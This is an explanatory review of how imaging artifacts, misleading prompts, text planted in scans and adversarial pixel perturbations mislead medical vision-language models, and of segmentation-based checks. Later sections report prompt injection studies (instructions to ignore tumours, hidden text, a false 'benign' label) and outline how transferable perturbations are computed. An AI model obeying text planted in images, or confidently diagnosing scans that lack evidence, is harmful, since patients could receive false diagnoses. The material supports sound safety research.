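# Adversarial artifacts and misleading prompts in medical vision-language models, and segmentation-based checks against them

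## How medical vision-language models and segmentation models work

A medical vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in text. For example, a doctor or hospital software gives it a chest X-ray and a question and gets back a word, a sentence or a draft report. A segmentation model takes an image and returns a mask, the set of pixels it assigns to an organ or a lesion.

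A VLM can give a wrong answer because the scan is blurred, someone has written on it, or the question contains a false claim. One way to catch such an answer is to check it against the output of a segmentation model, which works on the same pixels but never receives the question. How much this check can help depends on how both models work.

### From an X-ray and a question to an answer

Suppose a user gives a MedGemma model a frontal chest X-ray and asks, "Is there a pneumothorax?" (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). MedGemma is a family of medical models from Google whose weights anyone can download. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the software first resizes the X-ray to 896 by 896 pixels and rescales its brightness values to between -1 and 1. A 400-million-parameter image encoder then turns the picture into a list of vectors called image tokens. Google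 had tuned this encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, of which 32.6 million used patches of microscope slides. The remaining 635,000 used X-rays, CT and MRI slices, skin photographs and eye images.

The encoder compresses images heavily. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports 21,760 tokens for 85 CT slices, or 256 tokens per image, one for about every 3,100 pixels. Other designs keep more detail. The model in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) uses 1,024 tokens for a 512 by 512 X-ray, one for each square of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder has to preserve the thin line that marks the edge of a small pneumothorax, because it is the only part of a VLM that processes the image directly, as *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. The language model cannot check the image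 for details the encoder dropped.

Next, a small network called a projector converts each image token into a vector of the same length as the language model's word vectors. A tokenizer cuts the question into text tokens. *CWCD* (2026), a paper on writing chest X-ray reports, uses the usual notation v = λ(E(I)), where I is the X-ray, E is the encoder, λ is the projector and v is the resulting sequence of image tokens. The language model receives the image and text tokens as a single sequence, usually with the image first. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

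In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models*, Erickson and Salehi (2026) observed this last step by telling models to answer with one letter and reading the probability of each option. Suppose that for our X-ray "A" (yes) gets 0.3 and "B" (no) gets 0.7, so the model answers no. A sentence in the prompt or a change in the pixels would reverse the answer if it raised the probability of "A" above that of "B".

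This design doesn't mark the image as more trustworthy than the text. Both arrive as vectors of the same width, and the same layers process them. Some models add marker tokens, such as the chest X-ray model in *Attention Consistent Longitudinal Medical Visual Question Answering Guided by Vision Foundation Models* (2026), which has one before each image, one before the question and one before the answer. These tokens label the parts but don't indicate which to believe when they conflict. The design also doesn't separate questions from claims. For example, Google's team put the indication for a CT scan, which is the referring doctor's stated reason for it, into the same prompt as the slices.

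A trained model may still have learned to favour the image in some conflicts. The design leaves that to training, and training rewards whatever helps to predict the text. *Sage-Med* (2026), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, cites earlier evidence that accuracy follows how informative the text is more than how informative the image is. The laboratory's own comparison found that larger models gained mainly on text tasks, and that letting models reason before answering did not close the gap on images. (The weighing of one token against another happens in components called attention heads, which a later section examines.)

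### What a segmentation model receives and returns

A segmentation model outputs a grid of labels rather than text. The grid is the same size as the input image, and each pixel, or each voxel in a 3D scan, has a label, such as 0 for background, 1 for the left lung and 2 for the right. Ordinary arithmetic on the grid then gives a structure's area, volume or position, or which side of the body it is on.

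The simplest kind of segmentation model labels a fixed list of structures and needs only the image. TotalSegmentator, the best-known example, labels 117 structures in CT scans. *AnyCXR* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that labels 54 structures in chest X-rays, from heart chambers and lung lobes to single ribs. Neither model takes text, so the wording of a question cannot change its masks. However, each model can label only the structures on its list. The list in *AnyCXR* does not include pneumothorax, so the model can outline the lung but cannot mark air beside it.

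Other segmentation models need a prompt. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) describes the Segment Anything Model (SAM) as having an image encoder, a prompt encoder that turns a point or a box into position codes, and a decoder that combines the two into a mask. MedSAM is a version of SAM tuned on medical images with box prompts only. Someone has to draw the box, and drawing one assumes that there is something inside it. If the VLM draws the box, the segmentation model starts from the claim it should be testing.

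*Prompting with the human-touch* (2026) notes that text prompts remove the need for a box, and so avoid the variation caused by people placing boxes differently. BiomedParse accepts the names of 82 types of object across nine kinds of medical image. SAM 3, the latest SAM model, takes a short noun phrase or an example image and segments every match, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Visual Prompting* (2026). However, *Language-Guided Segmentation of Medical Images* (Qamar, 2026) reviews evidence that synonyms and abbreviations for the same target yield different masks, and that models handle negation badly. A text-prompted model can also draw a mask for an object that is not in the image. BiomedParse has a separate classifier to refuse such requests.

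The two kinds of model can also be joined. *RadDiagSeg-M* (Li, Royer and colleagues, 2025) gives a VLM special tokens that trigger segmentation. When the language model outputs one, that token's vector goes to MedSAM's decoder, which draws the mask. The mask lets a doctor see what the answer refers to, but it is a weaker test of the answer because the same language model produces both the answer and the vector that guides the decoder.

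Chest X-rays are harder to segment than CT scans for any kind of model. An X-ray flattens the chest into one plane, so organs overlap and a visible edge may not be the true edge of an organ. For example, the lung continues behind the heart and diaphragm, but its outline is usually drawn along the visible border between air and tissue. Dong and colleagues add that posture, breathing and beam angle change where anatomy appears.

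### Models in use in late 2026

Google announced MedGemma 2 on 3 December 2026 (Mohta and Golden, *Introducing MedGemma 2*, 2026). According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), it builds on Google's general model Gemma 4 and can look up patient records, and its small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, compared with 69.1% for its predecessor. MedQA consists of written exam questions, so the gain doesn't show that the model reads images better. Other medical VLMs include Lingshu, Hulu-Med and ClinFusion. Researchers also still use the older LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision for comparison. General models that accept medical images include OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Gemma 4, and the open Qwen and InternVL families. Much of the research uses small open models. *MedJev* (2026), for example, used twenty VLMs with 4 to 9 billion parameters as its baselines.

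Medical training alone does not put a model ahead of general ones. In the *Sage-Med* comparison, existing medical models trailed general models on 29 of 31 public benchmarks that combine images and text. Sage-Med-Preview, a medical model from the laboratory that ran the comparison, beat GPT-6.2-Sol at report generation and roughly matched it at locating things in images.

In November 2026, the public release of the segmentation tool TotalSegmentator was version 2.18, and version 3.1 was still in development. *UltraSAM3* (2026) lists SAT, UniBiomed, MedSAM3 and Medical SAM3 among the segmentation models that take text or concept prompts, and warns that ultrasound noise and artifacts can reduce the performance of such general models.

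### Measuring answers and masks

Suppose that a VLM answers the pneumothorax question for 200 X-rays, 20 of which show one.

| | Pneumothorax present | Pneumothorax absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 18 | 54 |
| Model answers "no" | 2 | 126 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, (18 + 126) / 200 or 72%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model finds, 18 / 20 or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, 126 / 180 or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it wrongly flags, 54 / 180 or 30%. Accuracy alone is misleading here because a model that answered "no" to everything would score 90% and miss every pneumothorax. The model in the table finds nearly all the real cases, but only 18 of its 72 "yes" answers are correct.

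Real models show this problem in a stronger form. Erickson and Salehi asked eleven yes/no questions about tubes and lines on each of 500 chest X-rays, and the correct answer was "yes" for 13% of the questions. The general model Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" to 65%, so its false-positive rate was at least about 60%, even if it caught every real case. Clef, a model built from Qwen3.8-27B to return a probability for each option directly, answered "yes" to only 3%, so it found at most about a quarter of the real cases. Yet both models ranked the cases fairly well. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.77 for Qwen and 0.81 for Clef, where guessing would give 0.5. Much of the error therefore came from the threshold each model used to separate "yes" from "no".

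Researchers evaluate a segmentation model by measuring how much its masks overlap an expert's. Suppose a model's mask covers 80 pixels and an expert's covers 120, with 60 pixels in both. The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes, 120 / 200 or 0.60. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap divided by the number of pixels that either mask covers, 60 / 140 or 0.43. For any single pair of masks, Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so Dice is higher unless the masks match perfectly or do not overlap. Comparing a Dice score from one paper directly with an IoU from another therefore overstates the first model's relative performance.

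*FennecSeg* (Mokhtari and Mokhtari, 2026) measured a mean Dice of 0.921 for TotalSegmentator 3.1 on the lung lobes, windpipe and heart in 109 test CT scans. VLMs locate things much less precisely. When Google's team asked for boxes on chest X-rays, MedGemma 1 4B reached a mean IoU of 3.1%, MedGemma 1.5 4B 38.0% and the much larger Gemini 3.0 Pro 39.1%. Drawing boxes on X-rays is a different task from segmenting organs on CT, so the gap is only indicative. One reason for it, according to *CheXanatomy* (2026), is that VLM training mostly matches whole images to whole texts, without encoding fine anatomy.

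A high Dice score indicates an accurate segmentation only if the reference mask is accurate. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), lung masks from a model called HybridGNet agreed with those in the public CheXmask collection at a Dice of 0.995 or better. CheXmask's makers had also used HybridGNet, so this agreement shows that the method is reproducible, but not whether the outlines are correct.

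If a scan does not include the liver but the model marks a few stray voxels as liver, the Dice score for that organ is zero. Mokhtari and Mokhtari therefore deleted any predicted piece smaller than about a third of a cubic centimetre, which raised the mean Dice of their abdominal model from 0.869 to 0.884. The filter removed 26 false detections but also 12 real structures. Such filtering improves the average, but it is less clearly worthwhile when the question is whether something small is present at all.

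### Three routes to a wrong answer

A vision-language model's answer can be wrong because of a fault in the image, something a person added to it, or the text given with it.

Image faults are artifacts that arise when a machine acquires or processes a scan, such as blur from patient movement, streaks from metal, or bad exposure. The encoder turns them into tokens along with the anatomy. VLMs are also poor at recognizing faulty scans. Erickson and Salehi had models grade motion in 436 brain MRI scans, 198 of which experts had scored as severe. Qwen3.8-27B rated at least 99% of the scans "none or minimal", while MedGemma 1.5 4B rated 93% "severe".

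Additions to the image include text embedded in the pixels, which a VLM can read much as it reads a prompt. They also include adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to pixel values computed to make the model answer wrongly. A perturbation can be too faint for a radiologist to notice.

A misleading prompt changes the text given to a vision-language model but not the image. For example, the user might ask "How large is the pneumothorax?" when there is none, state a wrong diagnosis, or paste in a clinical note that belongs to another patient. None of this affects a segmentation model that takes only the image as input, though blur or altered pixels can still cause errors in both models.

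Some of these routes can be used in an attack or can mislead the model by accident. Blur is nearly always accidental and an adversarial perturbation is always deliberate, but words on an image may be a technician's mislabelled stamp or an instruction planted by someone who wants a false report. A wrong clinical note may be a clerical error or fraud. The cause affects how to interpret an error rate. Accidents occur with some natural frequency, so an average over typical cases is a fair guide to the harm they do. That average is a less reliable guide to attacks, because an attacker looks for cases where the model fails and can try again after each unsuccessful attempt. An attacker who knows that a segmentation model is checking the answers can try to fool that model as well.

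## Imaging artifacts that change the diagnosis

A moving patient or a faulty scanner can cause artifacts that look like disease or hide real disease.

### How artifacts arise

Motion does the most harm in scans that take a long time. When a patient moves during an MRI, the image shows ghosting, faint displaced copies of the anatomy that blur its details. An X-ray exposure is almost instantaneous, but *Perceive and Calibrate* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that heavy breathing or movement can still cause streaks and lower the contrast. In optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses light to image the retina in cross-section, the eye drifts and makes tiny jumps. A ghost of a bright edge can look like a lesion, and blur can hide a small lesion.

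Noise is random variation in brightness from pixel to pixel. Hospitals lower the radiation dose in CT to protect patients, but the weaker beam makes the images noisier, so similar tissues are harder to tell apart. Noise can hide a faint lesion, but on a chest X-ray it can also look like one. Healthy lungs look dark because they are full of air, and pneumonia shows up as pale patches. Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* that any artifact that makes the lungs paler makes models more likely to diagnose disease.

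A bias field is a gradual change in brightness across an MRI image. It comes from an uneven magnetic field or from uneven sensitivity in the coil that picks up the signal. The same tissue looks brighter on one side of the head than the other, which can make healthy tissue look abnormal or reduce the contrast between a tumour and its surroundings.

Cropping happens when the patient is badly positioned or the field of view is too small, and it can cut the diseased part out of the picture. Rotation removes almost nothing but can still cause errors, probably because models learn mostly from images in a single orientation.

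Some artifacts come from the way a scanner builds its image. Sparse-view CT takes fewer measurements to reduce scan time and radiation dose, which leaves regular stripes. In MRI, if the field of view is too small, anatomy outside it folds back over the image, which is called aliasing. Radio interference causes banding, another stripe pattern. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tests both VLMs and segmentation models on simulated faults like these, and a later section covers how segmentation fails.

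### Weak artifacts on brain, eye and chest images

In November 2025, Cheng and colleagues published a test of five imaging artifacts: motion, noise, bias field, cropping and rotation. They used 200 brain MRI images, 200 OCT images and 200 chest X-rays. Half of each set was normal, and the rest showed brain tumours, disease of the macula (the centre of the retina), and COVID-19 or pneumonia, respectively. Software added each artifact at two strengths. Weak artifacts left the image readable, while strong ones were meant to make a diagnosis impossible.

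The test covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June and October 2024 versions), Llama 3.2 11B, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP gives a probability for each preset category, here "normal" and "diseased", instead of writing text.

| | Accuracy on clean images | Relative decline with weak artifacts | Share of strong artifacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.645 | 3.34% | 0.194 |
| Retinal OCT | 0.602 | 9.06% | 0.128 |
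| Chest X-ray | 0.604 | 10.46% | 0.115 |

The declines are relative to the clean score, so a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 counts as 28.6%. Individual results also differ widely from the averages. BiomedCLIP was the best model on clean X-rays, with an accuracy of 0.760, but weak noise cut this by 38.5% to 0.466, which is no better than guessing because half the images were normal.

Some artifacts raised accuracy. Weak cropping of brain MRI raised the accuracy of the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.739, a relative gain of 13.3%. Brain tumours tend to be large and central, so cropping mainly removed empty background. A weak bias field raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same task by 8.9%. Cheng and colleagues think GPT-4o may have refused to answer less often once the images had artifacts. It sometimes refused on ethical grounds, and the scoring counted refusals as errors, so the gain may not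 reflect better tumour detection.

A model's accuracy can also rise while it misses more disease. On clean brain MRI, BiomedCLIP had an accuracy of 0.770 and a sensitivity of 0.950, so it missed about 5 of the 100 tumours. With weak noise, its accuracy rose slightly to 0.801, but its sensitivity fell to 0.782, so it missed about 22. Accuracy still rose because the model correctly classified more of the healthy scans.

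When MedGemma was asked to reason step by step about chest X-rays, its stated reasoning contradicted its conclusion in 20.4% of cases on clean images and 42.7% on images with weak motion artifacts.

Cheng and colleagues checked the results on real artifacts with retinal photographs from a collection gathered at 147 Chinese hospitals. They compared 100 good images with 100 poor but readable ones, half of each showing diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes. Most models did worse on the poor images. MedGemma's accuracy was 41% lower and its specificity 77.5% lower. Some of the drop may reflect caution, because the scoring also counted a complaint about image quality as a wrong answer. Some may also come from differences between the cases, because the good and poor images were not versions of the same photographs.

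### What a small decline means when the baseline is low

These models were not much more accurate than guessing, so a decline of 3% or 10% removes a larger share of their advantage over it. Guessing scores 0.5 on a balanced set, and the models' average accuracy on X-rays was 0.604, a margin of 0.104. A 10.46% decline lowers that accuracy to about 0.541, which removes around 61% of the margin. The same calculation gives 53% for OCT and 15% for MRI. These figures are rough, partly because the average of the models' relative declines need not equal the decline in their average accuracy. Refusals can also push a score below 0.5 without any wrong diagnosis.

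Low baseline accuracy can also hide the effect of artifacts. Llama 3.2 classified most images as diseased, and MedGemma classified most as normal. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 on a balanced set, even when artifacts are added to the images. Cheng and colleagues therefore plotted only the three best models for each task in their main comparison of weak artifacts. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) marks the accuracy of a constant "Yes" on its charts.

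Better models can be insensitive to artifacts for a similar reason. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, GPT-5.1 did not score significantly better with the exam's images than without them, so blurring them could hardly have lowered its score. Claude models gained modestly from the images, and Gemini 3 Pro showed more progress in reading them.

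One remedy is to follow only the cases that a model first answers correctly and confidently. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) tried this with three open models, adding noise or blur in steps until the image was completely black. Only MedGemma gave enough correct and confident answers to study. LLaVA-Med and Ovis mostly gave the same answer to everything or declined to answer.

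Even this selection did not remove the lucky answers. MedGemma initially answered 128 yes/no radiology questions correctly, and 37 of those answers stayed correct at every level of noise and on the black image. The correct answer was "No" for 34 of the 37. A standard robustness test would count all 37 as successes, although the model can't have needed the image to answer them.

### Later models

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, March 2026) reported a larger test of 40 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test has 24,894 multiple-choice questions and covers seven kinds of medical image and 18 kinds of degradation. Three radiologists set two strengths for each kind of degradation, one that left the diagnostic features intact and one that made diagnosis hard but still possible. They also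 removed questions that were easy to answer from the text alone.

| Model | Accuracy on degraded images | Fall from clean images, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.7% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 5.1 |
| Average of all 40 | 58.8% | 3.6 |

The newer models were therefore still vulnerable. These averages combine both artifact strengths, and most of the loss came at the higher one. Across all models, image-formation faults such as sparse-view CT lowered scores by 5.4 points, motion by 4.6, noise by 3.2, blur and low resolution by 3.0, and changes in brightness or contrast by 2.0.

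Cheng and colleagues found noise especially harmful, but they used preset strengths, so their noise may have been stronger than their other artifacts. *MedQ-Deg* makes a fairer comparison because it uses radiologists' thresholds. The models also ranked in nearly the same order on 2,000 questions about real degraded images, which supports the ranking but doesn't show that performance falls by the same amount in practice.

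The test also measured confidence, by asking a model the same question ten times. If p₁ to p_K are the shares of its answers that went to each of K options, confidence is

C = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Ten identical answers give a confidence of C = 1, and an even spread across the options gives 0. With four options, nine answers of "A" and one of "B" give about 0.77. A model's overconfidence is its average confidence minus its accuracy. All the models were overconfident on clean images, and became more so as the images got worse. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model can still read a scan.

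### Asking a model to flag a bad image

The safe response to an unreadable scan is to say so and ask for another. Among strongly degraded images, the models in Cheng and colleagues' test flagged only 19.4% of the MRI images, 12.8% of the OCT images and 11.5% of the X-rays. These figures exclude BiomedCLIP, which cannot comment on an image, and Llama, which called most images diseased.

How often the models flagged images depended heavily on the artifact. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 94.5% of brain MRI images with strong noise and 82.5% of those with strong motion, but none with strong rotation. GPT-4o flagged 23.0% of the images with motion. The failure on rotation matters less than it seems, because a radiologist can rotate the image back.

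The prompt also made a large difference. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of MRI images with strong noise when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when the prompt allowed only a category such as "diseased" or "normal". A hospital that wants short, machine-readable answers may therefore lose most of the warnings. The paper gives the same 62.9% and confidence interval for motion, so one of the two results may be a mistake.

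On chest X-rays with weak motion artifacts, GPT-4o's sensitivity was 0.809 when the prompt restricted its answers and 0.331 when it reasoned step by step, because step-by-step reasoning led it to refuse more often.

*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) found that the prompt had a similar effect with skin images. The researchers covered the main lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma 4B for a diagnosis, which it gave in 88% of cases, usually naming a common skin cancer. When the prompt told it to describe the image first, it declined to diagnose in 72% of cases.

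An explicit "I don't know" option does not reliably keep a model from diagnosing degraded images. Hao and Floresca gave MedGemma this option throughout, and defined a breaking point as the first level of noise or blur at which its share of correct and confident answers was no better than always choosing the most common answer. At that point, MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 100% of the skin images, 65% of the noisy retinal photographs and 16% of the blurred ones.

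The order of the answer options affected the low figure for blurred retinal photographs, so it may not reflect good judgement. When the images were black and "I don't know" was the last option, MedGemma chose it for all 256 retinal cases. When the researchers moved that option to the start or the middle of the list, MedGemma never chose it. A test that uses only one order therefore can't show whether a model recognizes that the image contains no useful information.

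Newer general models were more cautious in an experiment that resembles severe cropping. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti et al., 2026) tested models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients after removing every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The models had to choose between two kinds of tumour or answer "unsure". A neuroradiologist who checked 30 of the cut scans chose "unsure" for all of them.

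| Model | Still named a tumour, T1 with contrast | Still named a tumour, T2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.9% | 22.2% |
| MedGemma 27B | 76.1% | 27.8% |

Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to answer "unsure" when evidence was lacking reduced how often it gave a diagnosis from scans with no visible tumour, to 20.0% for T1 and 2.2% for T2 (two standard MRI settings). The instruction barely changed its answers on complete scans, so it has little downside as a precaution, though it did not eliminate unsupported diagnoses.

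Models can also judge image quality as a separate task. In *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an image had a fault, what it was and how bad it was. Human experts answered 82.5% of the questions correctly and non-experts 62.5%. GPT-5 scored 69.0%, the later GPT-5.4 66.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 63.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 63.0%. GPT-5.4 was better than GPT-5 at naming faults and rating their severity, but it scored lower on yes/no questions, with 64.4% against GPT-5's 82.3%.

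The models judged mildly degraded images least accurately, averaging 56%, compared with 67% for severely degraded images and 72% for images with no fault. This is a safety concern because a person is likely to notice severe degradation anyway, while mild degradation can still affect the diagnosis.

A high detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate. A model like MedGemma 1.5 4B, which rated nearly all of Erickson and Salehi's brain scans as severely affected by motion, would reject nearly every bad scan but also most of the good ones.

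Whether a scan is good enough also depends on its purpose. *Toward Vision Language Model-based Assessment of Clinical Quality and Usability* (2026) points out that, for planning heart treatment, a noisy MRI can still be usable if the edges of the heart chamber are clear, while a less noisy one with poor edges is not. A request to flag bad images should therefore specify what the images are for.

### Repairing the damage inside the encoder

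In *Perceive and Calibrate*, published in December 2025, Xu and colleagues tried to correct the effect of artifacts without retraining the model. They first measured how much sparse-view CT reduced the performance of five models. On questions with a fixed set of answers, accuracy fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5-Mini, 5.0 for GPT-4o-mini, 11.4 for InternVL-3-9B and 13.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

The medical model Lingshu-7B also lost only 1.4 points on the fixed-answer questions, but it had trained on the dataset used to build the test. On open questions, its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, fell from 75.1 to 59.8. This was the largest drop among the five models, so the fixed-answer score had reflected little of the damage.

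The repair relies on the finding that the image encoder's vectors differ according to the artifact. The encoder processes an image in layers, each of which produces its own vectors. The method works as follows:

1. Take 100 pairs of images, each a clean image and the same image with a simulated artifact. Run them through the encoder and group the vectors for each artifact and type of scan into eight clusters at every layer.
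2. For a new image, find the nearest cluster at each layer. Each layer votes for a type of scan and an artifact, or for "clean", and the majority wins. Clean images go through unchanged.
3. If there is an artifact, take the pairs in the nearest matching cluster and subtract each noisy vector from its clean partner. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds p, the main direction of these differences.
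4. Replace the new image's vector f with f + αp at each layer, with α set to 0.05. The language model receives the corrected result.

Xu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows accuracy on questions with fixed answers.

| Artifact | Clean | With artifact | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI motion | 77.1% | 70.5% | 75.4% |
| MRI aliasing | 77.1% | 54.1% | 60.3% |
| MRI banding | 77.1% | 75.4% | 77.0% |
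| CT sparse view | 73.5% | 59.9% | 63.1% |
| CT low dose | 73.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| X-ray movement | 88.9% | 80.6% | 87.5% |

The repair recovered most of the loss from movement, but only about a quarter of the loss from aliasing and the two CT artifacts. This is to be expected, because the correction comes from other patients' scans. It can undo a shift that an artifact causes in every image, but it can't restore a lesion that the artifact has erased from a particular patient's scan.

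The model's MRI scores before repair are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 fixed-answer MRI questions. If so, motion reduced the number of correct answers by four and the repair raised it by three, while banding changed it by only one. Simpler prompt-based methods also did slightly better on both CT artifacts (63.6% on sparse-view images and 69.7% on low-dose ones), but they often made other results worse.

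In a hospital, the method would need matched clean and noisy examples of each artifact it is meant to correct. When a patient moves during a scan, there is no clean copy to match with the noisy one, so the examples have to be simulated. An artifact not included in the examples would get the correction for the known artifact it most resembled.

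## Text and perturbations added to the image

Someone who adds text or an adversarial perturbation to a scan can choose which wrong answer the model gives, whereas blur and noise only remove evidence.

### Why a model follows words in a scan

VLMs learn to read text in images (optical character recognition, or OCR) because much of their work involves documents, charts and signs. The words in such images are usually true and are often the best clue to the right answer. A model trained on them therefore tends to rely on words, which is a weakness when the words are false. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which covers general models, attributes this weakness to the large-scale training that aligns images with text, so it is not limited to one system.

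Embedded text can act as information or as an instruction. The word "benign" in the corner of a skin photograph is a claim about the lesion, while a sentence directing the model to report a healthy organ is an instruction, which developers train models to follow. The model processes either kind of text together with the user's question. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) compared models' internal activity on images with and without their text. In Qwen models, the layers about halfway through were the most sensitive to the text.

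Text added to an image can affect a model through its meaning as well as by covering part of the picture. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, put faint diagnostic phrases on photographs of skin lesions and measured how each phrase shifted the image's vector in BiomedCLIP. They compared the direction of the shift with the phrase's own vector, then subtracted the average result for unrelated phrases of similar length. A score of zero would mean that the meaning had no effect.

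The diagnostic phrases scored 0.37. Text of the same size and contrast but with no diagnostic content scored 0.04, and blur and compression scored 0.02. Neither of these two scores differed reliably from zero. Blur and compression moved the image's vector nearly as far as the phrases did (0.30 against 0.36), but in no particular diagnostic direction. The phrases moved it towards the diagnosis they named.

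### How much embedded text changes the answers

In February 2025, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues published an early demonstration on medical images, *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They took images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy, and asked four models to describe them. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to ignore the tumour, placing it in the prompt, in the image, or in another image shown just before.

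| Model | Tumours missed, no attack | Tumours missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attack success rate in this study is roughly the difference between the two columns, for example 67% for GPT-4o. Faint or tiny text, which a person could easily overlook, worked about as well on GPT-4o and Reka Core as large, clear text. Faint text worked less well on the Claude models, lowering Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate from 58% to 33%, perhaps because the model could not always read it. The study shows that the attack works on many kinds of scan, but three patients per type of image are too few to rank them.

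In a much larger test, *OCR-mediated modality dominance in vision-language models* (Akbasli, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) asked ten VLMs, none validated for clinical diagnosis, whether each of 600 brain MRI studies showed a tumour. The test took 27,000 calls to the models. The images carried either a visible radiology report or text that a model can read but a person cannot see. The researchers also tried a defence they call immune prompting, which uses the prompt to warn the model in several stages.

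| Condition | Median accuracy | Median false-positive rate | Median attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.69 | 0.41 | |
| Visible report | not given | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hidden text | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Hidden text, with warning prompt | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

With the visible report, all ten models reported a tumour in every healthy brain (specificity fell to 0.00). Hidden text doubled the median false-positive rate. The warning prompt recovered half of the lost accuracy, but three models still reported a tumour in every healthy brain.

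These errors were the opposite of those in 2025, when the added text made models miss tumours. A hospital therefore can't protect itself by choosing a cautious model, because the wording of the added text determines which way the answer shifts.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 through their public web interfaces in April 2026, using 52 close-up images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. The models classified 58.3% to 62.2% of the clean images correctly. Accuracy fell to 0% for Claude and Gemini and 1.9% for GPT-5.4 when each image had a single word in small print in a corner, "benign" on the melanomas and "malign" on the moles.

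Guessing would score about 50% on this set, so a score near zero means the models followed the word almost every time, even though it wasn't an instruction. Putting the word in the image file's metadata instead of the pixels had nearly the same effect, although the study could not determine how the web services pass metadata to the models.

The rest of each answer gave no sign of the error. The models' accuracy on seven other details they had to state, such as the patient's age and the body site, changed by only 1.6 points on average, and their stated confidence stayed level or rose. When asked three times about clean images, the three models gave inconsistent diagnoses for 15% to 25% of lesions, but with the false word added they repeated the same wrong diagnosis in 98% to 100% of cases. Asking again, a common way to check a model, would therefore have made the answers on tampered images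 look more reliable than those on clean images.

This was a worst case, because the researchers knew each diagnosis and always wrote the opposite. An attacker who didn't know the diagnosis would sometimes write the correct word.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation contains no readable words. If x is the original image and f(x) is the model's answer, the attacker adds a change δ to get

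x_adv = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε keeps the perturbation small. Many studies measure the perturbation's size as the largest change to any one pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 16/255, no pixel may become more than 16 steps brighter or darker, about 6% of the full range. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x_adv) differs from f(x), and a targeted attack succeeds if f(x_adv) is the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

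To find δ, the attacker calculates whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would move the model towards the wrong answer, changes the pixels accordingly and repeats the process. An 896 by 896 image has about 800,000 pixels, so these small changes can add up to a large effect. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

Computing the perturbation requires access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI keep private. Attackers can instead compute it on freely available models and use it on the private one. This often works because different image encoders learn similar features.

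*When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, April 2026) presents an adversarial attack for medical images. Earlier attacks, designed for ordinary photographs, left visible marks on grey scans. This one uses MedSAM to outline the region that matters for the diagnosis, then changes only patches of background. The changes are computed on four public image encoders and are meant to make the background resemble a false finding and to draw the model's attention away from the real one.

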